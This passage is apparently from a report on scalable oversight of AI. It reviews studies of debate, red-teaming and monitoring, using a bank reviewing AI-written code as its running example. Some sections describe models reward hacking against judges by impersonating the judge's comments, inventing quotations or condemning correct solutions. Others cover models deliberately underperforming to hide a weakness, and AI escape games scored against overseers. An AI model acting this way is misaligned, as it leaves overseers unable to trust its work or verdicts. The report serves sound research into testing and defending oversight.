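Shlegeris and Greenblatt acknowledge that their methods require people to understand how an AI might deceive them. They think it is much easier to come up with a deception than to carry it out, so testers should be able to keep up with models somewhat smarter than they are. They expect this to break down eventually.

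### Detective stories with a manipulative debater

In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested how easily a manipulative debater can sway people. They had language models debate which of two suspects was guilty in each of four short detective stories with known solutions. For each story they produced one plain debate and 16 in which one side used a manipulative style, for a total of 68. The styles exploited four weaknesses: giving early information too much weight, overlooking bad logic, trusting jargon and favouring longer answers. In half of the manipulated debates, the side accusing the real culprit used the style, and in the other half its opponent did. This let the researchers separate the effect of the style from the effect of being right.

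The analysis covers 369 people, who each read one debate but not the story, then chose which suspect was guilty, with a small bonus for a correct answer. On average, the manipulation shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2). Readers chose the first speaker's suspect 67% of the time when the first speaker was manipulative and 50% when the second speaker was. The average shift is half the difference between those figures, apart from rounding.

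The experiment can't show which style works. The estimates range from 7.1 points for bad logic to 11.1 for length, but all four intervals include zero, and the researchers planned for only 80 readers per style. The result for length is also hard to interpret because the longer speeches included an extra supporting reason, which might sway even a careful reader.

Before using a manipulated debate, Liu and colleagues showed it to six language models and compared the models' verdicts with those on the plain version. They kept the debate if at least one model moved towards the manipulated side and none moved away, and otherwise generated it again. The 8.6-point effect was therefore measured on manipulations that had already worked on at least one model, and it might have been smaller on an unfiltered set.

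It is reasonable for a red team to filter this way, since an AI trained for approval would also drop whatever didn't work. Liu and colleagues took their final measurement from people who had no part in the screening, so a manipulation that passed by luck could not inflate it. But models' responses don't reliably predict people's. Carro and colleagues found that debate made people more accurate and some models less accurate. The screening may therefore have thrown out manipulations that would have worked well on people, so 8.6 points can't be treated as a worst case either.

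Liu and colleagues rewrote only the manipulative debater's speeches, so the honest opponent never got to answer the manipulation. In a real debate, the opponent could have pointed out the bad logic, and the shift might have been smaller. On the other hand, the researchers didn't tailor the manipulation to individual readers or improve it over many rounds of human verdicts.

The study also used only four stories. Readers were right 63% of the time when the culprit's accuser spoke first and 41% when the accuser spoke second, which Liu and colleagues attribute to speaking order. But the order never changed within a story, so the gap could also come from differences between the two stories in one group and the two in the other. The interval around 8.6 points allows for chance in who took part but not in which stories they read.

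These readers did little better than chance overall, and people who are that unsure are easy to sway. Liu and colleagues measure the effect in log-odds, the logarithm of the odds of choosing a side. The same shift in log-odds would raise the error rate of a reviewer who accepts 1 leaky program in 100 to about 1.4%. That is a much smaller change than 8.6 points, but the new rate would still exceed the bank's limit. Whether experts reading code are as easy to sway is unknown.

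Recognising the manipulation may help readers resist it. The 88 readers who correctly identified the manipulative side chose its suspect 48% of the time, against 63% for everyone else. But Liu and colleagues asked about manipulation only after the verdict, so some readers may have called a side manipulative because they had already rejected it.

The researchers told the debaters to use these styles, but in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) a model learned manipulative tricks while being trained on a judge's verdicts.

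### What 3,000 clean trials prove

Suppose the bank gives its reviewers 3,000 leaky programs and they catch every one. If their true miss rate is p, the chance of a clean run over n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest miss rate that the bank can't rule out with 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

> (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

With no misses in 3,000 trials, the bank's upper limit on the failure rate, p, is about 0.1%. One miss would raise it to about 0.16%. At an hour each, the 3,000 reviews would take one person about a year and a half. Kaur (2026) calculates in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that ruling out a failure rate of 0.01% takes about 30,000 clean trials.

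Test cases that resemble one another provide less information. If the bank makes its 3,000 programs from 120 templates, 25 from each, and the correlation between results from the same template is 0.1, the programs provide about as much information as 880 independent ones. The upper limit is then roughly 0.34%.

Even with perfect independence, the limit applies only to programs drawn the same way as those in the test. Suppose reviewers always miss one rare kind of leak that makes up 1 in 100,000 leaks in the pool the bank draws from. There is a 97% chance that none of the 3,000 programs contains it. If an AI later learns to produce only that kind, the reviewers will miss every leak, even though the calculation was correct. Kaur points out that a clean test places no limit on failures in real use unless something links the two sets of cases.

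A red team can look for the rare kind of leak instead of waiting for it to turn up in a sample. But if an expert makes 100 attempts, each guided by the results of the last, Kaur counts the whole campaign as one trial. Its value as evidence depends on how often such campaigns succeed against bad reviews and against acceptable ones. In Kaur's illustration, these rates are 90% and 10%. A failed campaign divides the odds that the review is bad by nine, so a bank that started at 50% would lower its estimate to 10%. If a second team starts from scratch and also fails, the chance falls to about 1.2%. But if the success rates are 90% and 85%, because the team can fool almost any reviewer, one failed campaign only lowers the chance from 50% to 40%.

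A successful red-team campaign doesn't show how common the failure will be. The talk *Scalable Oversight and Understanding* notes that searching for situations that bring out a particular behaviour in a model doesn't measure how likely those situations are in the real world. If a red team gets 40 of 100 leaky programs past the reviewers, the miss rate on ordinary programs could still be close to zero, and the miss rate against an AI trained for approval could be close to 100%. The bank therefore needs random samples to estimate the first rate and a red team to investigate the second.

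*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes reporting the share of deliberate sabotage attempts that a company's oversight of AI research catches, overall and for each type of task. The breakdown would show whether the misses are concentrated in one type. The test has to be run in a closed copy of the company's working environment, which may be less realistic than the original. It also doesn't measure whether an AI would attempt sabotage without being told to.

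### Testing the testers

When a red team fails to fool the overseer, either the review is good or the red team is weak. Image classifier researchers have faced this problem for years. Tiny changes to a picture can make a classifier mislabel it, and many published defences against such changes looked strong only because their inventors tested them with weak attacks.

*Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, 2022) introduces a check on the attacks used to test defended image classifiers. The researchers keep most of the defended network but replace its final stage, so that some small change to each test picture is certain to fool it. They then run the original attack on this weakened network. If the attack finds nothing, its failure against the real defence is no evidence of safety. For 11 of 13 published defences, the original attack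 failed the check. Later work had already broken nine of those 11, and Zimmermann and colleagues found that stronger attacks broke the other two.

They also ran a random search with about as many tries as the attack. If random search finds the planted weakness, the check is too easy, and an attack that passes it has shown little. They added a second check for defences with a separate detector for suspicious pictures, because an attack could pass the first check while ignoring the detector. An attack that passes every check may still be too weak to find a subtler flaw in the real defence.

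The bank could do the same by secretly giving its red team a version of the review with a known blind spot. For example, the reviewers' software might never show them one folder of the program. If 18 of 20 separate campaigns exploit the blind spot, the estimated success rate is 90%, with a 95% interval from 68% to 99%. This is the first of the two rates in Kaur's calculation. The bank should also submit randomly chosen leaky programs to the weakened review, to check that the blind spot isn't too easy to hit. It should plant other blind spots in the debate and the final decision. The second rate is harder to estimate because the bank would need a review it already knows is acceptable.

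The red team's resources should match those of the AI it stands in for. If that AI will learn from 50,000 verdicts, a red team that sees 50 can't show what the AI might learn. The team should know the rules of the review, see past verdicts and have a copy of the review to practise on, since training on verdicts can teach an AI much of the same information. Shlegeris and Greenblatt's sketch limits the red team to the training resources developers use for their own models, which keeps the test focused on what ordinary training could produce.

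The red team may also have to worry that the model it trains is misaligned and will deliberately do badly in the test to protect a weakness the model could exploit later. Shlegeris and Greenblatt think that training can overcome this in most important settings, and they suggest first checking whether the model can interfere with its own training. They make an exception for behaviour that training almost never gets a chance to reward. For example, if a model would misbehave only on seeing a secret phrase that nobody on the red team knows, the team can't use training to elicit the misbehaviour. Auditors can practise on a related problem by searching for an objective that another team has hidden in a network.

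## Training a model against the overseer's verdicts

An AI can learn to fool its reviewers even if no red team rewards it for doing harm. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, an overseer scores them, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. If the overseer wrongly approves some attempts, training makes those more likely too. A model that learns to win approval this way, without getting better at the task, is reward hacking.

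Suppose the bank trains an AI on its reviewers' verdicts, 10,000 programs at a time. In the first batch, 500 programs have a crude leak, which reviewers miss 0.1% of the time, and 10 have a subtle leak, which they miss 90% of the time. On average, the reviewers approve 9.5 leaky programs, fewer than 2% of the leaky ones, but 9 of those 9.5 have the subtle leak. If the task is so hard that most of the AI's honest attempts fail, programs with a subtle leak are approved more often than its other attempts. Training then makes subtle leaks more common, and the overall miss rate rises towards 90%.

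Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tested this account in *Which Loopholes Get Found?* with a small model that learned mathematics from the verdicts of other models. For each kind of worthless answer, they multiplied how often the model produced it before training by how often the judge accepted it. In all 12 main runs where the model came to exploit its judge, it first exploited the kind of answer with the highest product. This was also the kind that the judge accepted most often in only six of those runs. One judge was 97.9% accurate on a fixed set of answers and another 93.3%, yet on hard problems the model exploited the more accurate judge in three runs out of three and the less accurate judge in one.

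The researchers had to teach the model these worthless answers first, because it almost never produced them by itself. In control runs without that step, it exploited nothing in 300 rounds of training. A short training run without any hacking is therefore weak evidence that the overseer has no exploitable flaw.

### Keeping the answers out of training

To see whether a model is improving or just winning approval, experimenters need tasks whose answers they know but keep out of training. Using those answers in the reward would correct the overseer's mistakes, so the run would no longer test the overseer. Without known answers, experimenters couldn't tell whether rising approval came from better work or more convincing errors.

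In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained a model on its own verdicts about school mathematics problems and made it answer without working through them. The share of answers it approved rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20%. Models from other developers also accepted the new errors. Even a panel of three that had to be unanimous accepted 55% of the wrong answers.

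The judge accepted about 1% of wrong answers when it had to commit to its own answer before using the proposed one, compared with 72% when its instructions were only to recompute the result. But this judge could solve about 93% of the problems by itself. The bank's reviewer can't write her own million-line program in an hour to compare with the one she is reviewing.

Experimenters also need a run that uses the true answers, to show how much the model could have learned. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two small models on school mathematics against several judges. The judges' approval rose, but accuracy on new problems stayed flat or fell. One judge accepted a solution that was correct except for its last line, which gave the sum of 5, 8 and 28 as 31. When the reward was based on the true answers, the larger model's accuracy rose by 5.4 percentage points, so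 the judges' verdicts had limited its learning. The smaller model made no detectable progress even with true answers, so its flat accuracy can't be attributed to the judges.

### A solver, a critic and a weaker judge

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Google DeepMind, August 2026) tested debate in this way. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, an AI judge supplies the reward. The team trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class against a smaller judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which they never updated. The tasks were competition mathematics problems with known final answers, half for training and half for measurement. The judge could solve 66.7% of the measurement problems by itself. The model in training started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

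In the single-player baseline, a copy of the model called Alice writes a solution. The judge votes on it eight times, and her reward is the share of votes that accept her answer. In the debate, a second copy called Bob criticises the solution before the judge votes. If Alice earns 0.75, Bob earns 0.25, and training on both roles updates the same model. A further run rewards Alice for matching the true answer, which sets an approximate ceiling. In a blog post about *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, the researchers explain that they keep only Alice's first answer once training ends, and that Bob serves only to make her reward more accurate.

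The team tracked the reward, the accuracy of Alice's answers and the Matthews correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth, all on problems outside the training set.

| Source of the reward | Reward | Judge's correlation with the truth | Accuracy of solutions | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | Keeps rising | Falls steadily | Rises, then falls | 72.63% |
| Judge after a critique | Rises less | Stays stable for much longer | Rises more slowly, then levels off | 74.74% |
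| True answers | Rises | Not applicable | Rises, then levels off | 77.30% |

Under the baseline, Alice learned to insert remarks written to look like comments from the judge or Bob. These appeared in about 90% of her solutions by 30% of the way through training, and in almost all by 60%. Meanwhile, the judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With Bob in the game, Alice didn't develop these tricks, though she still skipped steps and sometimes declared a problem faulty.

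Such tricks also carry over easily to new problems. When a judge supplied the reward, the reward on unfamiliar problems stayed much closer to the training reward than when it was based on true answers. The researchers suggest that a judge's weaknesses are much the same across problems, whereas mathematical skills are more specific. If so, an AI that learned to fool the bank's reviewers on small programs might be able to fool them on large ones straight away.

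### What the 45% measures

The peak accuracies give the share of the gap that debate recovered:

> (74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 ≈ 45%

This figure is quite uncertain because it comes from three baseline runs, four debate runs and only one run with true answers. If the ceiling were 75.85%, the bottom of its 95% interval, debate would have recovered 66% of the gap. The team calculates a 99.87% probability that debate has the higher peak, but acknowledges that this is overconfident because the calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

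The comparison also gives the baseline an advantage, because the researchers found each run's peak by checking the true answers. A developer without those answers would see the baseline's reward still rising and would probably train past the peak, losing accuracy without noticing. With debate, accuracy levelled off, so stopping late did little damage. The researchers consider this stability more important than the extra two points, which is surely right for tasks that nobody can check.

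Both methods produced a model that solved more problems than the judge could. This is encouraging for oversight in general, since it means a weak judge's verdicts can train a model to outperform the judge. Debate mainly helped by keeping the model from losing those gains.

### A weaker judge and an extra round

The team then weakened the judge by turning off its step-by-step reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words, so that it could rarely solve a problem alone. Its verdicts were least reliable without a critic, more reliable with one, and most reliable when Alice could also reply to Bob. With Alice's reply, the solutions became nearly as accurate as those produced with the standard judge and a single critique.

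With the standard judge, the extra round brought no benefit. Longer debates may be worthwhile only when the judge is too weak to check the first exchange alone.

The debaters' arguments were less encouraging. Against the weakened judge, Bob routinely invented quotations or falsely claimed that Alice had misread the problem. When Alice could reply, she answered with capital letters and accusations. The judge's verdicts still improved, perhaps because her replies drew its attention back to the mathematics, but the researchers say they don't know why debate keeps the judge's performance stable.

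They also told Alice to give wrong answers. She did so at first, but training soon overrode the instruction, and she reached about the same peak accuracy as usual. The team calls this a relatively mild test. The reward still came from convincing the judge, and solving the problem correctly was probably the easier way to do that.

### When the critic exploits the judge

Bob also trains on the judge's verdicts, so he can learn to exploit its mistakes too. In early runs with no length limit, Bob's critiques became much longer, he won almost every debate, and the accuracy of Alice's solutions collapsed. Limits of 50, 100 or 150 words prevented this. The team believes debate training will probably lead to judge hacking unless the rules restrict the players. Asking Bob to be honest isn't enough. One version of his instructions told him to confirm correct solutions, but he learned to attack them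 anyway because he got more reward when Alice lost.

A word limit could also keep a critic from explaining a real flaw. Bob can report in 150 words that line 412,006 skips a password check, but he might need several pages to show that customer data escapes through a chain of nine functions, each harmless alone.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* discusses a concurrent experiment that had a more troubling result. Wells and colleagues (2026) also trained a solver and a critic on competition mathematics with a weaker model as judge. The solutions became more accurate than without a critic, but the judge increasingly rejected correct ones. The critics had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotional language. In a longer version of the debate, the critic first agreed with the solution, then attacked it in the last turn, when the solver could no longer reply.

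The solver probably kept improving because training compares attempts at the same problem. If a judge accepts 10% of correct solutions and 2% of wrong ones, correct solutions still receive a higher reward on average. Such a judge could train a good programmer, but the bank couldn't use it to approve programs because it would reject 90% of the correct ones. Training can therefore improve the solver's work while the oversight gets worse, so experimenters need to report both the quality of the work and the accuracy of the judge.

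The DeepMind team suggests that the difference arose because training had little left to improve in Wells and colleagues' experiment. Their model could already solve most of their easier problems, and the judge could already assess most solutions. The team thinks this is why Wells and colleagues weakened the model by limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens (words or pieces of words). The DeepMind runs used harder problems and more capable models, and training adjusted all of the model's parameters.

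This may be right, but the two experiments differ in too many ways to tell. Even on harder problems, the DeepMind critics also came to dominate the game until the team imposed a word limit. This suggests the limit matters at least as much as the choice of task.

Developers could avoid the problem if an untrained critic worked as well, but the evidence conflicts. In the DeepMind team's preliminary runs, a critic that didn't train alongside Alice did no better than the baseline. The research group Arcadia Alignment got a different result in 2026 with a method that needs less compute: generating many solutions and critiques and keeping those that the judge scores best. On programming problems, choosing solutions by the judge's score alone made them less accurate, and adding an ordinary critique reversed this. Selecting the most effective critiques made no further measurable difference. But the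 main analysis covered only 28 problems, and selecting among finished answers can't teach a model a trick to use on every problem, as training taught Alice to impersonate the judge.

### Rewarding the exploit in a word game

*Evaluating Oversight Robustness with Incentivized Reward Hacking* (2025) rewarded its model for misbehaving, whereas the DeepMind team only told its model to misbehave. The experiment used a simplified version of Codenames, a party game in which a player gives a one-word clue to lead a partner to some words on a board and away from others. Each board had six good words and four bad ones. A fixed program guessed words in order of their similarity to the clue and stopped at the first bad one. The clue's true score was the number of good words guessed by then. A small language model learned to give clues by training on an overseer's estimates of that score.

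The overseers were short programs, so the experimenters could choose their flaws exactly. A negligent overseer ignored two of the bad words and so tended to overrate clues. A biased overseer considered every word but halved the similarity between the clue and two of the bad words. The overseer worked either alone, with a list of the words the clue was meant to suggest (the game's version of consultancy), or with a second model that named bad words the partner might guess before one of those targets.

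The experimenters trained most combinations twice. In the second run, the model earned a bonus for clues that the flawed overseer rated higher than a flawless one would. The table gives the average true score.

| Overseer | Help | Ordinary training | With a bonus for fooling the overseer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawless | None | 3.29 | 3.29 |
| Negligent | None | 2.78 | 1.73 |
| Negligent | List of targets | 2.70 | 2.35 |
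| Negligent | Critiques | 2.95 | 2.87 |
| Biased | None | 2.69 | 1.46 |
| Biased | Critiques | 2.60 | 2.40 |

When the negligent overseer worked alone, its average score fell only from 4.22 to 4.00, while the true score fell by more than a point. Ordinary training had exposed only part of this weakness. Even training with the bonus didn't find the worst case. A simple search that picked the best of eight random clues under the same bonus lowered the true score further, to 1.12.

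Critiques protected the negligent overseer because it no longer had to look for bad words itself. The experimenters point out that their code guaranteed this. With critiques, the overseer made just over two comparisons per clue, while a flawless overseer working alone made about nine. Critiques couldn't correct the biased overseer, which still misjudged the words the critic named. With critiques and the bonus, its verdict was right only 65% of the time.

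The game shows how to run such a test, but it can't show which flaws people have. Its critics also could only name a word, so they had no chance to bluster. The bank could copy the design using small programs whose leaks it knows. If an AI with the bonus gets many more leaks past the reviewers than one without it, the reviewers have a weakness that ordinary training hasn't exposed.

### Short solutions, model judges and known answers

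None of these debate runs used human judges. The evidence closest to the bank's situation comes from *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), in which people checked a model's work before and after training. They had three minutes for a question about a story and ten minutes for a program. Training raised the share of wrong answers that people accepted from 41% to 65% on the story questions, and by 18 points on the programs. It barely improved the model's accuracy on either task.

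Wen and colleagues trained against substitutes for these people's verdicts. For the stories, they used a model that imitated earlier human judgements, and for the programs, they used the two simplest automatic tests. Tricks learned against a substitute can therefore work on people too. The experiment didn't include a critic, so we don't know whether one would have prevented this. The study by Carro and colleagues doesn't settle the question either, because the debates that helped people came from models that hadn't been trained against a judge.

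All of these tasks also had answers that somebody could check. For tasks without checkable answers, the DeepMind team suggests training with a weak judge and scoring the results with a stronger one. That would catch errors that fool only the weak judge, but both judges may miss some of the same errors. In Zhou's experiment, a model more than three times the size of the one being trained accepted 57% of the smaller model's wrong answers before training and 77% after. The bank would need to show that its stronger judge does better than this on programs whose leaks the bank already knows.

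The objects were also short. In the DeepMind runs, the judge read Alice's whole solution every time, so Bob never had to find one bad line among a million. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained debaters on passages of several thousand words. They used the prover-estimator protocol, in which one side assigns probabilities to the other's claims. The debaters settled into strategies that exploited the estimator's weaknesses or conveyed no useful information. Guan and Hou attribute this to a mismatch between the strategies the theory rewards and those training can find. But their debaters started from a model with only about a billion parameters, which may be too small to argue well about a long passage however it is trained.

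## Whether accuracy holds as the object grows

Researchers use the word "scaling" for three different changes. The object can get larger, as when a program grows from 1,000 lines to a million. The AI that makes it can get more capable, so that its flaws may be harder to spot in a program of the same length. Or the overseer can get more resources, such as hours, rounds of debate or helper models. Evidence about one change is only weak evidence about the others. Finding that reviewers do better in two hours than in one, for example, shows that more time helps, but not whether one hour is enough for a program ten times as long.

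To test the bank's claim about size, experimenters need to plot two error rates against program length, how often reviewers accept leaky programs and how often they reject sound ones. The same AI has to write all the programs. The review budget can stay at one hour or follow a rule, such as ten extra minutes for each tenfold increase in length, but experimenters have to state it in advance. Otherwise they could keep the errors flat by spending more time on each larger program. The logarithmic bound for debate doesn't provide either curve, because it limits how much a judge reads and assumes that she never misreads it.

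### How errors add up

Suppose a reviewer splits a program into 1,000 parts and sends each to an assistant who is right 99.9% of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 1,000 answers are right is

> 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 37%

For the 20,000 functions in the bank's program, the chance that every answer is right is about 1 in 500 million. Some tasks do need every answer to be right, such as adding up 1,000 subtotals.

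The bank's question is different because errors add up only for sound programs. The reviewer accepts a sound program of 1,000 parts only if she gets 1,000 correct reports of "no leak", so false alarms would make her reject 63% of such programs. To reject a program with one leak, she needs only a correct report on the leaky part, which she gets at least 99.9% of the time, however many other parts there are. As programs grow, this kind of review comes closer to rejecting all of them, but an experiment that counted only missed leaks would show no deterioration.

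Repeating each check helps a great deal if the errors are independent. If three assistants judge each part and the majority decides, the verdict on a part is wrong only when at least two of them err:

> 3 × 0.001² × 0.999 + 0.001³ ≈ 0.000003

All 1,000 verdicts are then right about 99.7% of the time. With 20,000 parts, this falls to 94%, but five assistants per part would raise it to 99.98%. A few extra votes per part can therefore offset a large increase in size.

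Human reviewers fall far short of 99.9%. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) cites a study of the Mozilla project in which 54% of code reviews failed to identify bugs in the changes they approved. Those reviews covered whole changes, so the miss rate for a single function may be lower, but probably not 500 times lower. Majority voting makes the miss rate worse when reviewers miss a bug more than half the time. If three independent reviewers each miss 54% of bugs, the majority misses 56%. The bank could instead reject a change whenever any of the three objects. That would cut the misses to 16%, but a false alarm from any one reviewer would then block a sound change.

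### Errors that occur together

Voting also stops working when the assistants make the same mistakes. Suppose a tenth of each assistant's errors come from a blind spot that all of them have. Extra votes then can't correct the errors on one part in 10,000, so the chance of judging all 20,000 parts correctly can't exceed 0.9999²⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 14%.

Bowkis and colleagues trace shared errors to the AI agents, the human reviewers and the research process. Agents share weights, training data and training methods, people share biases, and separate pieces of work often rest on the same assumptions. In their example, ten research papers each give evidence that a new AI isn't secretly pursuing its own goals. If each paper had an independent 10% chance of being wrong, the chance that all ten were wrong would be one in ten billion. But if all ten rely on one theory of how AI agents behave, and that theory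 has a 10% chance of being false, that chance could be close to 10%.

Bowkis and colleagues note that errors can be linked within a group even when no two of its members are correlated, so comparing reviewers in pairs won't always reveal the problem. Suppose three reviewers each miss 1% of leaks, and each pair misses 1 leak in 10,000 together, as independence predicts. If the third reviewer always misses the leaks that the other two both miss, all three together miss 1 leak in 10,000, rather than the 1 in a million expected with full independence. The links can also change suddenly. If a new AI learns to interfere with its own training, every paper that assumed it couldn't becomes unreliable at once. A bank that measures how often its assistants err together would therefore have to repeat the measurement for each new model.

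Splitting a task also helps only if the parts are easier to judge than the whole. Most oversight protocols assume that one person can judge each part clearly and correctly. Bowkis and colleagues object that some parts of a hard question are themselves hard, such as how much one experiment tells us about whether an AI is safe. Experts may disagree about those parts, and nobody knows how often splitting makes them easier. Larger programs will contain more functions whose handling of customer data is a matter of judgement.

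One suggestion is to reduce the number of parts. An AI would condense a large body of research into a few new results, and a second AI would try to predict the original conclusions from them. More accurate predictions would indicate a better condensation. People would then have fewer uncertain judgements to combine, though they would depend heavily on what the first AI kept.

### An opponent who picks the part

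If a debate ends with the judge ruling on one disputed part, and she errs at random 0.01% of the time, her verdict is wrong 0.01% of the time however large the object is. But she may instead misjudge the same 0.01% of parts every time, perhaps because they use a feature of the programming language that she misunderstands. A program with a million parts then contains about 100 that she gets wrong, and a dishonest debater who knows which they are can win by steering the debate to any one of them.

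The chance that a program with n parts contains at least one such part is 1 − 0.9999ⁿ, which is 10% for 1,000 parts, 63% for 10,000 and more than 99.9% for 100,000. A judge who examined every part herself with the same accuracy would have the same chance of making at least one error. If an opponent can find the parts she would misjudge, debate still saves her time, but it no longer prevents errors from accumulating.

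Random testing is a poor defence because the bank would need to see about three million judgements without a mistake to be 95% confident that she misjudges fewer than one part in a million. A second judge with different weaknesses would help much more. If each judge misjudges 0.01% of parts and their mistakes are unrelated, a million-part program has only about a 1% chance of containing a part that both misjudge. Whether any two real judges have unrelated weaknesses has to be measured, for the reasons that Bowkis and colleagues give.

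### Code that passes its tests and does the wrong thing

In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI monitors can find changes that a program's own tests miss. Their benchmark, AgentMonBench, includes 100 repositories (folders holding all of a program's code), each with a document describing what the program should do. They altered five of the documented behaviours in each program. For example, a scoring program that should accept only exact matches might now accept any answer with a similar meaning.

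AI models made the alterations. One model picked a behaviour, a second changed the code and wrote a new test for that behaviour, and a third rejected changes with side effects. The repository's existing tests had to pass before and after the change, and the new test had to pass on the original code and fail on the altered code. The researchers then combined the five changes and ran each new test again. It had to pass when only the other four changes were present and fail when all five were, which shows that the test responds to its own change and not to the other four. Human reviewers also read the description of each change, and two of them agreed on 468 of the 500. The bank could use the same procedure to plant its leaks.

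Eight models then searched for the alterations. They had the document and the exact number of changes, five, and could search the code and read it in blocks. In another condition, a fixed program organised the evidence for them. It grouped each result in the code with the conditions and operations that produce it, linked functions that call or supply one another, and showed the relevant groups beside matching passages from the document.

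| Monitor | Location, direct reading | Location, organised evidence | Explanation, direct reading | Explanation, organised evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 0.560 | 0.708 | 0.678 | 0.710 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.555 | 0.681 | 0.690 | 0.730 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.464 | 0.671 | 0.598 | 0.598 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.403 | 0.455 | 0.268 | 0.288 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.294 | 0.425 | 0.223 | 0.268 |

All scores run from 0 to 1. The location score measures how much the lines a monitor named overlap with the altered lines. For each repository, the monitor gets full credit on the explanation score only if it describes all five changes correctly, and half credit if it gets four right.

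Organised evidence raised all eight models' scores for locating the changes but barely improved their explanations. With a simpler form of organisation, a map of which functions call which, six of the eight located the changes less well than with direct reading.

Better searching would not have fixed most of the remaining errors. Sun and colleagues found that, for the changes that three of the models failed to locate with organised evidence, the monitor had been shown the altered code in 69% to 77% of cases. AI agents also overlook evidence in their own records. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) used a language model to analyse 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 72% of them, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it.

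The monitors knew that every repository contained changes, so the main scores don't measure false alarms. In a separate test, GLM-5.3 with organised evidence raised a warning for 76% of 50 altered repositories and 12% of 50 that needed no warning. For GPT-5.6 Luna, the figures were 86% and 58%. GLM-5.3 was the better of the two, but it still missed about a quarter of the altered repositories, far more than the 1 in 100 that the bank would tolerate. The repositories were also tiny by the bank's standards.

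### What the size groups can show

Sun and colleagues also sorted the repositories by length. For GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Luna, the average location score with direct reading fell from 0.557 in the shortest third to 0.429 in the longest. With organised evidence, the average for the longest third was 0.544. Organised evidence also raised scores on the shorter repositories, so these results don't show that it removed the effect of length.

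Each third contains different programs, so the longer ones may have had harder changes as well as more code. The range of sizes is also too narrow for extrapolation. The median input length rises from about 12,700 tokens in the shortest third to 31,900 in the longest, a factor of 2.5. The score with direct reading would reach zero at about 96,000 tokens if it kept falling by the same amount for each added token, or at about 700,000 if it fell by the same amount for each doubling. A program of a million lines has roughly ten million tokens, far beyond either point.

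The monitors could also make up to five reads of as many as 2,400 lines each, enough to cover most of these repositories in full. The analysis is therefore better evidence about attention over a long text than about judging from a limited amount of reading. It also provides no direct evidence about people, because all three monitors were models. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) found that human reviewers were much better than AI agents at catching maintainability problems, so a curve for people could have a different shape.

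### When the maker gets stronger

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, varied the models instead of the objects. In each of four games, one model tries to escape oversight and another tries to stop it. The researchers rate the players with the Elo system from chess, in which a player's chance of winning depends on the difference in ratings:

> chance that the overseer wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − overseer's rating)/400))

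Players with equal ratings each win half the time, and a player rated 400 points lower wins about 9% of games. The researchers gave each model a rating for each role in each game. They fitted lines relating these ratings to the model's general rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on chatbots' answers. A 400-point gap in general rating can correspond to a larger or smaller gap in a particular game.

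| Game | The overseer's task | Estimated success at a general gap of 400 points |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Find the hidden killer among the players | 13.5% |
| Debate | Pick the right side | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden malfunction in a short program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated company | 9.4% |

These estimates already assume that oversight can proceed in steps, with a trusted model overseeing a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. They use the number of steps that gives the best chance of every step succeeding. Debate's success rate of 51.7% is barely above the 50% a judge would get by guessing, though it is far higher than the rates for the other games.

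Stronger models won more often at Backdoor Code mainly because they more often wrote malfunctions that worked. The overseer was no more likely to miss a working malfunction when a stronger model wrote it. The overseer's lower success rate against stronger models is therefore poor evidence that better programmers write flaws that are harder to see. The bank should count only leaks that work, because otherwise it would credit its reviewers when an attempted leak simply failed.

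The gap in ability and the size of the object can vary independently. A reviewer might be fooled by a 30-line program from a brilliant AI and still do well on a million lines by an ordinary contractor. Backdoor Code used programs from programming contests, and Engels and colleagues acknowledge that real attacks can span many files. More capable models write longer programs, so in practice the gap and the size will grow together, and the bank has to test them together. Suppose greater length raises the miss rate from 1% to 3%, and a stronger maker raises it from 1% to 4%. Both changes together would raise it to 6% if the increases add and 12% if they multiply, and testing each change separately can't show which.

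### Longer texts with the same flaw

Comparisons of different objects often mix length with other kinds of difficulty. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* reports that AI reviewers find fewer bugs in larger changes to code, but also fewer when a change mixes program code, tests and settings. In *An Empirical Study of Foundation Models for Variability-Induced Compilation Errors* (2026), an AI agent looked for faults in 100 C files. It found 96% of the faults in files of up to 1,793 lines and 88% of those in the 25 longer files, which had up to 7,238 lines. That difference is only about two extra misses. The number of macros, which are named settings that can switch parts of the code on or off, seems to have mattered more. The agent found 79% of the faults in files with at least 14 macros and almost all of those in the other files.

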